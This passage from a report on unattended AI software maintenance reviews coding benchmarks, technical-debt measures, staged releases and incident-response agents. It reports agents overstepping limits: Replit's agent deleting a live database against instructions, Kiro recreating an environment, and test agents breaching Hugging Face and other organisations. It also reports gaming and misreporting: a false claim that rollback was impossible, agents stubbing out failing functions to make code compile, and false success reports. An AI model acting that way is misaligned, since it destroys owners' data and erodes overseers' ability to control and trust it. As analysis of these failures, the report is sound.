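A value of 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means that they have broken every test that used to pass. The EvoScore combines the values a₁ to a_N from all the rounds, with a weight γ (gamma) that can favor the later ones:

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

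With γ = 1 every round counts equally, and with γ = 2 each round counts twice as much as the one before. In the following invented case, the old code passes 100 tests and the developers' later version passes 150.

| Round | Hasty agent: tests passed | Normalized change | Careful agent: tests passed | Normalized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 0.6 | 110 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 135 | 0.7 | 120 | 0.4 |
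| 3 | 130 | 0.6 | 135 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.5 | 145 | 0.9 |
| EvoScore, γ = 1 | | 0.60 | | 0.55 |
| EvoScore, γ = 2 | | 0.56 | | 0.73 |

The hasty agent ranks higher if all rounds count equally, but the careful one does if later rounds count more. An owner who plans to keep a program for years should prefer the careful agent.

The choice of γ also changed the ranking of the real models. As γ rose, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell, and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. The Claude models barely moved because they led by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues guess that the companies train their models with different priorities.

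EvoScore can hide damage because it depends only on the total number of passing tests. An agent that repaired ten tests and broke ten others would score the same as one that did nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the zero-regression rate, the share of runs in which the agents never broke a working test. In the edition of the paper that covers 20 models, most have a rate below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceed 0.5.

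A zero-regression rate of 0.5 over twenty rounds corresponds to a regression risk of about 3.4 percent per round. At that risk, an agent would complete 200 rounds without a regression about once in a thousand tries. The stronger models often finished early, so the same rate would mean a higher risk per round for them.

The tests caught every one of these breaks, unlike the ones in the city's example, which went unnoticed. SWE-CI also counts a break even if the agents repair it in the next round. An agent in real use could run the tests before handing over its work, and would probably avoid many of these regressions.

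### How the damage builds up

Single commits are awkward units for this kind of test because one may fix a typo and the next may rewrite a whole module. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to group the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a set of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. The agent under test works in one copy of the code throughout. It can start a milestone once it has completed the ones that milestone depends on.

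The researchers also set each milestone as a separate task that started from the developers' own code, and the best models scored over 80 percent on these. When agents had to build on their own earlier work, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, scored 38 percent. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent on the separate tasks and 21.1 percent when building on its own work.

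These scores are not shares of milestones solved. They combine recall, the share of a milestone's new tests that pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks old tests, much as in SWE-Chain:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passed all the new tests but broke 17 old ones, its precision would be about one half and its score about two thirds, even though more than 99.7 percent of the old tests still passed. A score of 38 percent therefore doesn't mean most of the program has stopped working.

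A stricter measure is the share of milestones in which an agent passed every new test and broke no old tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13 percent, and most of the milestones that agents got right came early in the series. The benchmark was first called EvoClaw, and the lay summary of the *EvoClaw* paper mistakenly gives the 13 percent as a share of whole projects.

The problems were mostly with old features. Recall grew at a nearly steady pace through the series, while precision leveled off for every model. The agents kept adding new functions as the existing code got worse.

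Deng and colleagues tracked individual tests in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 from the first failure until the agent fixed the fault or the series ended. In the later stages, failures inherited from earlier milestones, together with tests that could no longer run, increasingly outnumbered new mistakes. A second model that reviewed the causes attributed about 57 percent of the failures to logic errors and the rest to missing parts or unnecessary edits. In the camera network, a time conversion error in the search could likewise spread to the export and then to the program that deletes footage after thirty days.

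In the middle of a series, agents needed fewer steps than on the same milestones in isolation, probably because they already knew the code. Near the end, the number of steps rose sharply. Some agents edited rapidly and others gave up. Agents that read more of the code tended to score higher, and the lowest scores came from those that kept editing the same files while rarely running tests. These are only correlations, and a better model may both read more and write better code.

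Training a model specifically for coding did not always help with long series of changes. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, scored 13.5 percent, while the general model scored 23.3 percent.

SWE-CI gives weaker evidence that regressions get worse over time. They became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 of the 20, each regression affected fewer tests as the rounds went on.

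### Technical debt in agent code

Code can pass every test and still be hard to change. Programmers call this technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A shortcut saves time at first but makes each later change a little more work. Suppose the city's agent wrote separate code for the clock change in the search, the export and the map. If Parliament abolished the clock change, the agent would have to find and edit all three.

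*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured debt in programs that agents had written from scratch. The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the program should do. It then receives new requirements in several steps, and at each step it has to extend its own program in a new session, without the earlier conversation. The descriptions cover only what a user would see, and the agent never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add other programming languages, so an agent that built the first version around Python has to rewrite much of it.

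The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without a fault. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed 14.8 percent of the checkpoints under the strict rule, which also requires the program to pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints. It passed 28.1 percent when only the new tests counted, and 66.8 percent when only the tests of core functions did. Its programs usually did their main job but failed on some detail.

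Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of debt. One, erosion, is how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few overgrown functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and increases with each condition and loop.

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with a complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

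Suppose a program has one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines, and four functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67. If the agent split the large function into four like the others, erosion would fall to zero.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The researchers compared both measures with the histories of 473 Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

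| | Agent code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Erosion rose over time | in 77% of runs | in 53% of projects |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project runs from one sampled commit to the next, so the last row compares different kinds of steps. The list of wasteful patterns also comes partly from agent-written code and complaints on social media, so it is likely to match agent code more often. The difference in average erosion is harder to dismiss because that measure doesn't depend on the list.

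Other studies found similar weaknesses. In SWE-CI, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that followed surface rules such as line length and naming better than the developers' code did, but all 20 scored lower than the developers' code on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 small C++ tasks with hidden checks on code structure. Of 483 results, 64 passed every ordinary test but failed the structure check.

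Some of those failures are a matter of taste. In one task, agents had to make an addition function work for four types of number. Most wrote a separate one-line copy for each type instead of one general function. Many C++ programmers would accept the four copies, which would become a burden only if the list of types kept growing.

### Better instructions

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether better prompts could prevent the decline. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another told the agent to write a plan before coding. With the list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8 percent (29 checkpoints) to 9.2 percent (18). The same prompt did not change GPT-5.3 Codex's strict score.

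The agents started with cleaner code under these prompts, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the series when it had the list of bad habits. The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12 percent on average. The page of instructions for dependency updates worked better, perhaps because directions on where to search are easier to follow than advice about style.

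### Whether the debt matters to an agent

Tangled code slows people down because they have to hold it in their heads. An agent can read a 240-line function in a moment, so tangled code might matter less to it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) tested this directly.

One study took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each task, the researchers emptied the functions that the developers' fix would change and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests that the original code had passed and did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original code.

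Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent code than on developers' code in 12 of 16 comparisons, and equally well or better in the other four. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some comparisons rest on very few tasks. One benchmark had only 16 tasks that all four models could share, so a single task moved the score by six points. The totals are more reliable. In 454 cases, the outcome depended on whose code the agent started from, and in 64 percent of these the agent succeeded only on the developers' code.

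Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished these cases. Changes in how a function handled bad input helped predict which version would cause trouble, while the complexity of the agent's rewritten functions did not. For example, a developer's function might stop with an error where the agent's carried on with an empty default value. With such a change, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

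The camera network could easily have such a fault. Suppose the developers' lookup function stops with an error when given an unknown camera number, while the agent's version returns an empty list. Both pass the tests, because no test uses an unknown number. After the next change to the search screen, it displays an empty list as "no footage". An operator who mistypes a camera number then concludes that the camera recorded nothing that night.

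This explains only part of the gap. A second model checked the failed tasks in which the agent had changed how bad input was handled, and it traced only about a fifth of those failures to the change. The study also had only two steps and used models from 2025 and early 2026.

The finding still weakens the case for erosion as a warning sign, since erosion measures complexity. Complexity may start to hurt only after many more than two changes. Agents may also cope with tangled code and fail for reasons that counting the paths through a function can't detect. None of these studies settles the question, because SlopCodeBench shows that erosion and failure both increase over a series of changes but doesn't show that one causes the other.

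### Scores of newer models

Models have kept improving on single tasks. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, at 97 percent, though to score that high it must have passed most of the tasks that OpenAI considers flawed. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, reported that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavior tests in 62.1 percent of attempts on Senior SWE-bench, a set of harder single tasks. This was 40 percent more than its predecessor.

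Scores are much lower when code quality also counts. On that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* with 39.3 percent. Snorkel AI removed five of the tasks after it caught agents copying fixes from newer published versions of the software.

Results on long series of changes have improved more slowly. The table comes from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. The company helped fund the benchmark. The table shows GPT-5.5, the best model in the original paper, and some newer models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

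| Model and effort setting | Strict | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
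| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, passed 32 of the 196 checkpoints under the strict rule, three more than GPT-5.5. Core scores rose by up to seven points, so the newer models get the main functions right more often, but they are hardly better at keeping a program free of faults from one step to the next.

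Verbosity has fallen for some models. GPT-6 Astra's 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, if the measure has not changed since the paper. In the two rows for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's code was much less eroded with more reasoning, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints. This suggests that cleaner code alone does not raise the pass rate.

The strict score may have leveled off for reasons unrelated to the models. A single mistake on a minor detail at the second checkpoint can make a model fail every later one. Some tests may also require behavior that the descriptions don't specify, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem to make sure it had a solution, but nobody knows what score a careful engineer would get.

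Results on the other two benchmarks looked more encouraging earlier in the year. In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains grew in 2026. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.3 percent in the Claude Code harness, against 25.9 percent for Opus 4.5. The SWE-Milestone paper doesn't include models newer than Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries, so it doesn't show whether that pace continued.

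### What the benchmarks make easier and harder

In each of these benchmarks, people decided how the software should change. The agents in SWE-Milestone received specifications averaging 1,348 words. A model wrote these from the developers' finished code, and experts checked that they contained everything necessary. The city's agent would more often receive a one-sentence request from a police sergeant. The projects in SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone are also public, so the models may have seen the later versions in training. SlopCodeBench reduces that risk by using handwritten problems.

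The benchmarks also differ in which tests agents can see. The architect in SWE-CI reads the tests for the version that the developers eventually wrote, while agents in SlopCodeBench see no tests. The city's agent would be somewhere in between, with existing tests for old features but only its own tests for a new one.

Comparisons with people are weak too. The developers' version passes every test in SWE-CI because the researchers took the tests from that version. Its passing them doesn't show that a team of engineers would reach the same version from the same instructions in twenty rounds without running a test. The papers on the three benchmarks report no such trial, so the scores don't show how much worse agents are than people. Records of merged code from real projects don't provide this comparison either, because people also make most of the later changes to agents' code.

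The benchmarks are harder than real maintenance in one important respect. If an agent breaks something, it has to carry on from the broken code, whereas a normal project would reject a change that made old tests fail, or undo it afterwards. If the city's tests caught nine out of ten bad changes and the system rejected them, a risk of 1 percent per change would fall to 0.1 percent, and the chance of a clean year would rise from 13 to 82 percent.

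Rejecting changes that fail old tests could prevent most of the damage in SWE-Milestone, since the researchers found it by running such tests. But under a strict rule, an agent that cannot get a change past the tests makes no progress. The weaker models in SWE-CI often used up all twenty rounds without meeting the remaining requirements. If the unfinished change were a security fix, the vulnerability would remain.

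Nor can a system reject or undo a change if nothing reveals the fault, and the engineer's clock repair passed every test.

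## Releasing changes and handling outages without an on-call engineer

Some faults appear only after a change is released, because no test reproduces every user, disk and unusual recording in a real system. The last two steps of the maintenance loop, releasing a change and watching the result, are meant to catch these faults.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a new version goes to a few machines first, then to more, and finally to all of them. The small first stage is the canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. Suppose the city's software runs on 40 servers with 100 cameras each. A release program could work like this:

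1. It installs the new version on one server and leaves the old version on the other 39.
2. For a set time, it compares that server with the rest on crashes, memory use, search speed and gaps in the recordings.
3. If the numbers stay within their limits, it installs the new version on four more servers, then 15, then the last 20, and waits after each step.
4. If a number crosses its limit, it puts the old version back. This is an automatic rollback.

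Software can release changes and handle some outages without a language model. In 2020, Amazon's engineers described a system in which nobody watches an ordinary release, and Spotify had automatic canary releases before it tried agents. Kubernetes, a widely used program that runs other software across many servers, automatically restarts crashed programs and stops a release when the new copies fail to start. But people chose the limits for these systems and were called when the automation could not fix a problem.

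A canary can also miss rare faults. Suppose the city's operators make 2,000 searches a day, spread evenly over the servers, and the new version crashes on one search in 200. The canary server handles 50 searches a day, so the chance that it crashes at least once on the first day is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. The city would have to wait twelve days for a 95 percent chance of seeing a crash. If the release closes a security hole and the owner has only three days, as federal agencies did with the OpenSSH hole, the chance of seeing a crash in that time is about 53 percent.

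Monitoring detects only what somebody decided to measure. The search that returned one clip instead of two was fast and produced no error, so a canary release would not have caught it. Spotify's faulty dependency upgrade also passed the company's checks but failed in production.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old version of a program but does not undo the other changes the new version made. Suppose a new version of a program that deletes footage after thirty days misreads the date and deletes it after three. Rolling back would not recover the footage, but a backup could. In January 2017 an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted the live database by mistake, and the company then discovered that its regular backups had not been working. It lost only about six hours of data because someone had happened to make a copy by hand that day.

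Changing the database format can break rollbacks. Suppose the new version converts the time of every clip from local time to universal time. If the city rolls back, the old version reads the converted times as local time and finds the wrong footage. Engineers avoid this by storing the new times beside the old ones and deleting the old ones only when no version needs them. An agent could do the same, but the tests would also pass if it overwrote the old times.

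Rollback does nothing for a dead disk or a burnt-out power supply, and it reopens any security hole that the new version had closed.

The recovery tools can fail too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again at every start and could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. In October 2021 a maintenance command cut off Facebook's data centers. A program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The outage also disabled the engineers' tools, so some engineers had to travel to the data centers.

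Automation can itself cause outages. In October 2025, a 15-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. The company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, an article about a smaller, later incident. Two automatic processes had interfered with each other and left a database service without a working address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to step in.

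### How an incident agent works

An incident agent is a coding agent whose harness also gives it access to a live system's alerts, logs and some of its controls. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into detection, triage (judging how serious the problem is and who should handle it), diagnosis and mitigation (getting the service running again).

Detection relies mostly on fixed rules. *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark for AI maintenance agents, has 44 such rules. One raises an alert when, for a full minute, at least a tenth of requests to a service take longer than a second. A single fault can trigger many alerts, so the agent first has to work out which ones come from the same fault.

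The agent then looks for the cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose front page was showing errors. The front page depends on the shopping cart, which gets stock information from an inventory service. In the cart's log, messages about the inventory service refusing a connection appeared 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it. Successful stock lookups fell from 3,205 to none. The fault therefore lay with the inventory service, although customers saw the errors on the front page.

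An agent with live access can test a hypothesis about the cause of an outage, for instance by sending a request to an inventory service. It then restarts a program, adds servers, corrects a setting, rolls back a release or writes a patch, and checks whether the service has recovered. The agent can get this last check wrong. IBM and UC Berkeley labelled 310 runs of an incident agent using a catalogue of failures that includes giving up too soon and reporting a success that did not happen.

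### Finding the cause

Early results were poor. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that the best agents resolved 11.4 percent of the scenarios for running live systems. On OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures from three company systems, Claude 3.5 found the cause in 11.3 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 34.9 percent, which LLM Stats lists as self-reported.

A successor to ITBench has 59 tasks, each a frozen record of an incident. According to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a model scores zero on a task if it misses any of the true causes. Otherwise its score is the percentage of its answers that are correct, so a model that names both true causes and two programs that were not at fault gets 50 percent. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later ranking by Artificial Analysis with 56.2 percent. Longer investigations did not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview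 averaged 83 turns and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent.

Bi and colleagues report much higher figures. They tested agents on 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA, and counted an answer as correct if the cause the agent ranked first was the true one. Agents using the three best-performing models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right in 74 to 87 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for random guessing. But the researchers excluded cases with several faults at once or no visible evidence of the fault, and they told the agent when the incident had happened. An unattended agent would have to handle the excluded kinds of cases and work out the timing itself.

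The same study found that agents did better when the model could choose what to look at. On three mid-priced models, simple harnesses that left this choice to the model got 65 to 77 percent right. Published agents that followed prescribed investigation steps got 16 to 53 percent, partly because those steps sometimes skipped the log that contained the answer. This result favors owners without experts, who could not write such procedures.

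Models can also name the right cause without having confirmed it. GPT-5 did this in about 30 percent of the 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026). This is riskier when the agent acts on its answer than when it only names the cause, because it may change a live system based on a guess.

*Blast Radius Bench* (2026), from the monitoring company Edge Delta, tested newer models on 17 cascading failures, in which the program that raises the alarm is usually the last one affected, not the source. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 34 models with a score of 0.726, and the best pass rate was 65 percent. This is a small test by a vendor.

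### Repairing a live service

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in running systems. The agent had to explain the fault and then fix it, and an automatic check decided whether the service had recovered. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7 percent of runs. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and recovered by itself, its success rate fell to 53.7 percent. Agents tended to assume that the first odd thing they found was the cause.

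The table shows how often agents both explained and fixed the fault in runs without the added disturbances. The older problems come from the benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench.

| Agent and model | 34 older problems | 43 similar ones | 13 of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
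| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The new kinds of problems include failing hardware, which the city would often face. In one, a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

Other new problems were failures that sustain themselves after the trigger has passed. In the city, a short power cut might make all 4,000 cameras reconnect at once. The servers would be too busy to answer in time, so the cameras would try again, and the overload would continue long after the power came back. Agents usually found one half of such a problem, such as the hasty retries, but none connected it with the other half.

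Agents can sometimes repair a fault they have misdiagnosed. Their repairs worked in 68 to 89 percent of runs when the diagnosis was right and in 22 to 62 percent when it was wrong. They succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis by matching a symptom to a common remedy or by trying again when the fault persisted. Stratus, which can undo a failed attempt and start again, had the highest repair rate, 78.5 percent. A repair without a correct diagnosis may be enough for an owner who only wants the cameras working again that night, but the fault can return.

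Each SREGym problem starts with a fresh system and a clear task. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of a running service for 90 minutes, in which about sixty faults arrived, often several at once. Most faults lasted between four and twelve minutes, and some came from code changes that had passed the service's own tests. The agent ran every two minutes, with its notes and the alerts so far. It earned a third of a point for linking alerts to a fault, another third if it then named the cause, and the last third if it also repaired the fault in time.

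The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a model once per turn to diagnose the fault and propose a repair. The second best, with 33.5, was a table that matched each alert to one action, such as a rollback when errors rose or a restart when a program crashed, and it used no model. Codex scored 8.1 and 20.4 with the two models tested, and Claude Code scored 13.4 and 14.3. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

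Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that agents do best when left to themselves. Bi and colleagues gave the agent one known incident and up to an hour, while Tian and colleagues gave it many overlapping alerts and less than two minutes per turn. Fixed rules probably help most with sorting alerts.

Some agents did harm. Compared with taking no action, Codex increased users' failed or slow requests by about 32 percent with the model Kimi K2.5 and reduced them by about 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna.

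Much of this is due to the load. The next table shows results for a simple agent that runs on Kimi K2.5 and picks one tool at a time.

| Faults per run | Repaired | Correctly linked, diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| about 60 | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The short runs also left each fault in place until the end, so the comparison is rough. No city has sixty faults an hour on a normal day. The researchers used mid-priced models, spent less than $8 per run, and did not test human engineers, who might have been overwhelmed too. Still, a city keeps someone on call for the hard hours.

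In one pair of runs, a release had pointed a service to a version of the program that did not exist, and the remedy was a rollback. The best method rolled back after three minutes. Claude Code found the right service but first tried two useless changes to the service's settings, and its rollback came too late. A release program that monitored its own releases might have undone the change without any diagnosis, but that works only for faults that a release caused. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and settings accounted for 39.5 percent of serious incidents.

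Companies already use agents to handle live errors. According to Sentry's *Signal*, the code editor company Cursor has one agent that reads crash reports every day and another that proposes fixes, which helped cut its most common crash by up to 80 percent from its peak. People at Cursor review every fix. At Factory, which makes coding agents, an agent handled a database error within minutes after a release by adding a missing index, which the error message had specified exactly. Sentry sells the error reports that these agents read.

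### The Amazon outages

In December 2025, an AWS tool that customers use to view their spending went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their actions.

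Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a user error, a role with the wrong access rights, which it says could have led to the same result with any tool or by hand. It also says that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro had deleted anything. But it introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

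A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times as cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that blocked checkout, account pages and prices for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story republished by Ars Technica.

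Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denies the headline's claim about a new approval rule, and points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. The newspaper had earlier reported that several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes.

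Outsiders cannot determine whose account of the causes is right, and the episode is poor evidence of how often coding agents break live systems. Amazon's account is more useful for a city without engineers, because an agent working alone would read the same outdated wiki, with no engineer to catch the bad advice before it affected the live system. After the December incident, Amazon added a check by a second person.

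### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs for its users. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from the live ones.

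The incorrect claim that the rollback would not work could have done as much damage as the deletion. An unattended agent that reached the same conclusion would have had no reason to try the rollback, and the records would have stayed lost.

### Agents that go beyond their task

An ordinary release script does only what its code specifies. An agent can choose any command its credentials allow, and its developers have trained it to complete tasks. When a rule or a missing permission blocks a task, the agent may try to work around it, as it would a missing library. An agent can run a command even when its instructions forbid it, as Lemkin found.

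Agents commonly overstep the incident they are handling in mild ways. In *SRE-Marathon*, 35 percent of the actions of the simple agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna touched services outside the incident it said it was handling. No agent in the study attempted an operation the researchers had forbidden, such as deleting the whole environment.

Two AI companies disclosed far more serious cases in the summer of 2026. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes how its agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills in July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models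 had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After an agent got past a network filter in September, it also paused tool use by its most capable models until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

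These agents were in tests that asked them to attack something, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a maintenance agent would act outside its task. They are better evidence of how hard agents are to supervise, because Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, even though OpenAI has far more people watching its systems than a city would.

The usual protection is to give the agent few permissions. The city could let it restart programs, add servers and roll back releases, but not delete footage or change its own access rights. Backups could be kept behind a separate password that no agent has. Some outages would then last until a person came, because the agent wouldn't be allowed to fix them. Someone would also have to keep the password, check that the backups work and know how to restore them.

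## How long agents have worked alone, and who looks after their code

If an outage has to wait for a technician, the period of unattended maintenance is over. The public evidence on how long such periods could last comes from timed tests, a few large projects that agents worked on for days or months, and what later happened to code that agents wrote.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

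chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the model completes the task half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the latest value within the range METR considers reliable. METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that its current tasks cannot measure horizons above 16 hours well. Newer models have probably gone further, by an unknown amount.

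A 12-hour horizon describes the size of a task by how long it would take a person, and the agent may finish in much less time. It does not mean that an owner can leave an agent alone for 12 hours. Each task also starts fresh, as in most benchmarks, so a mistake in one has no effect on the next.

Most of the city's tasks are short, but there are hundreds of them, and each builds on the last. If the city's agent has a horizon of 12 hours and k is 1, it would succeed at 12 out of 13 one-hour tasks, or 92 percent, and fail about 15 times in a year of 200 tasks. To fail only once in a thousand one-hour tasks, it would need a horizon of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. If the horizon doubled every four months, in line with several recent estimates, models would reach 1,000 hours in the spring of 2028. This projection is rough at best, because METR did not design the curve to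 estimate rare failures and the trend may not last. Tests would also catch many failures, and the agent could try again.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes.

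*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in Rust. Up to 64 agents worked at once for 11 days and added about a million lines. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. This is an insider's account, since Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased Anthropic model.

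Sumner was the only engineer supervising the port. He spent about three hours with the model working out how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo one another's work with version-control commands, so he had the model rewrite their instructions. Later, agents assigned to make the code compile replaced failing functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents, and this stopped within hours. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

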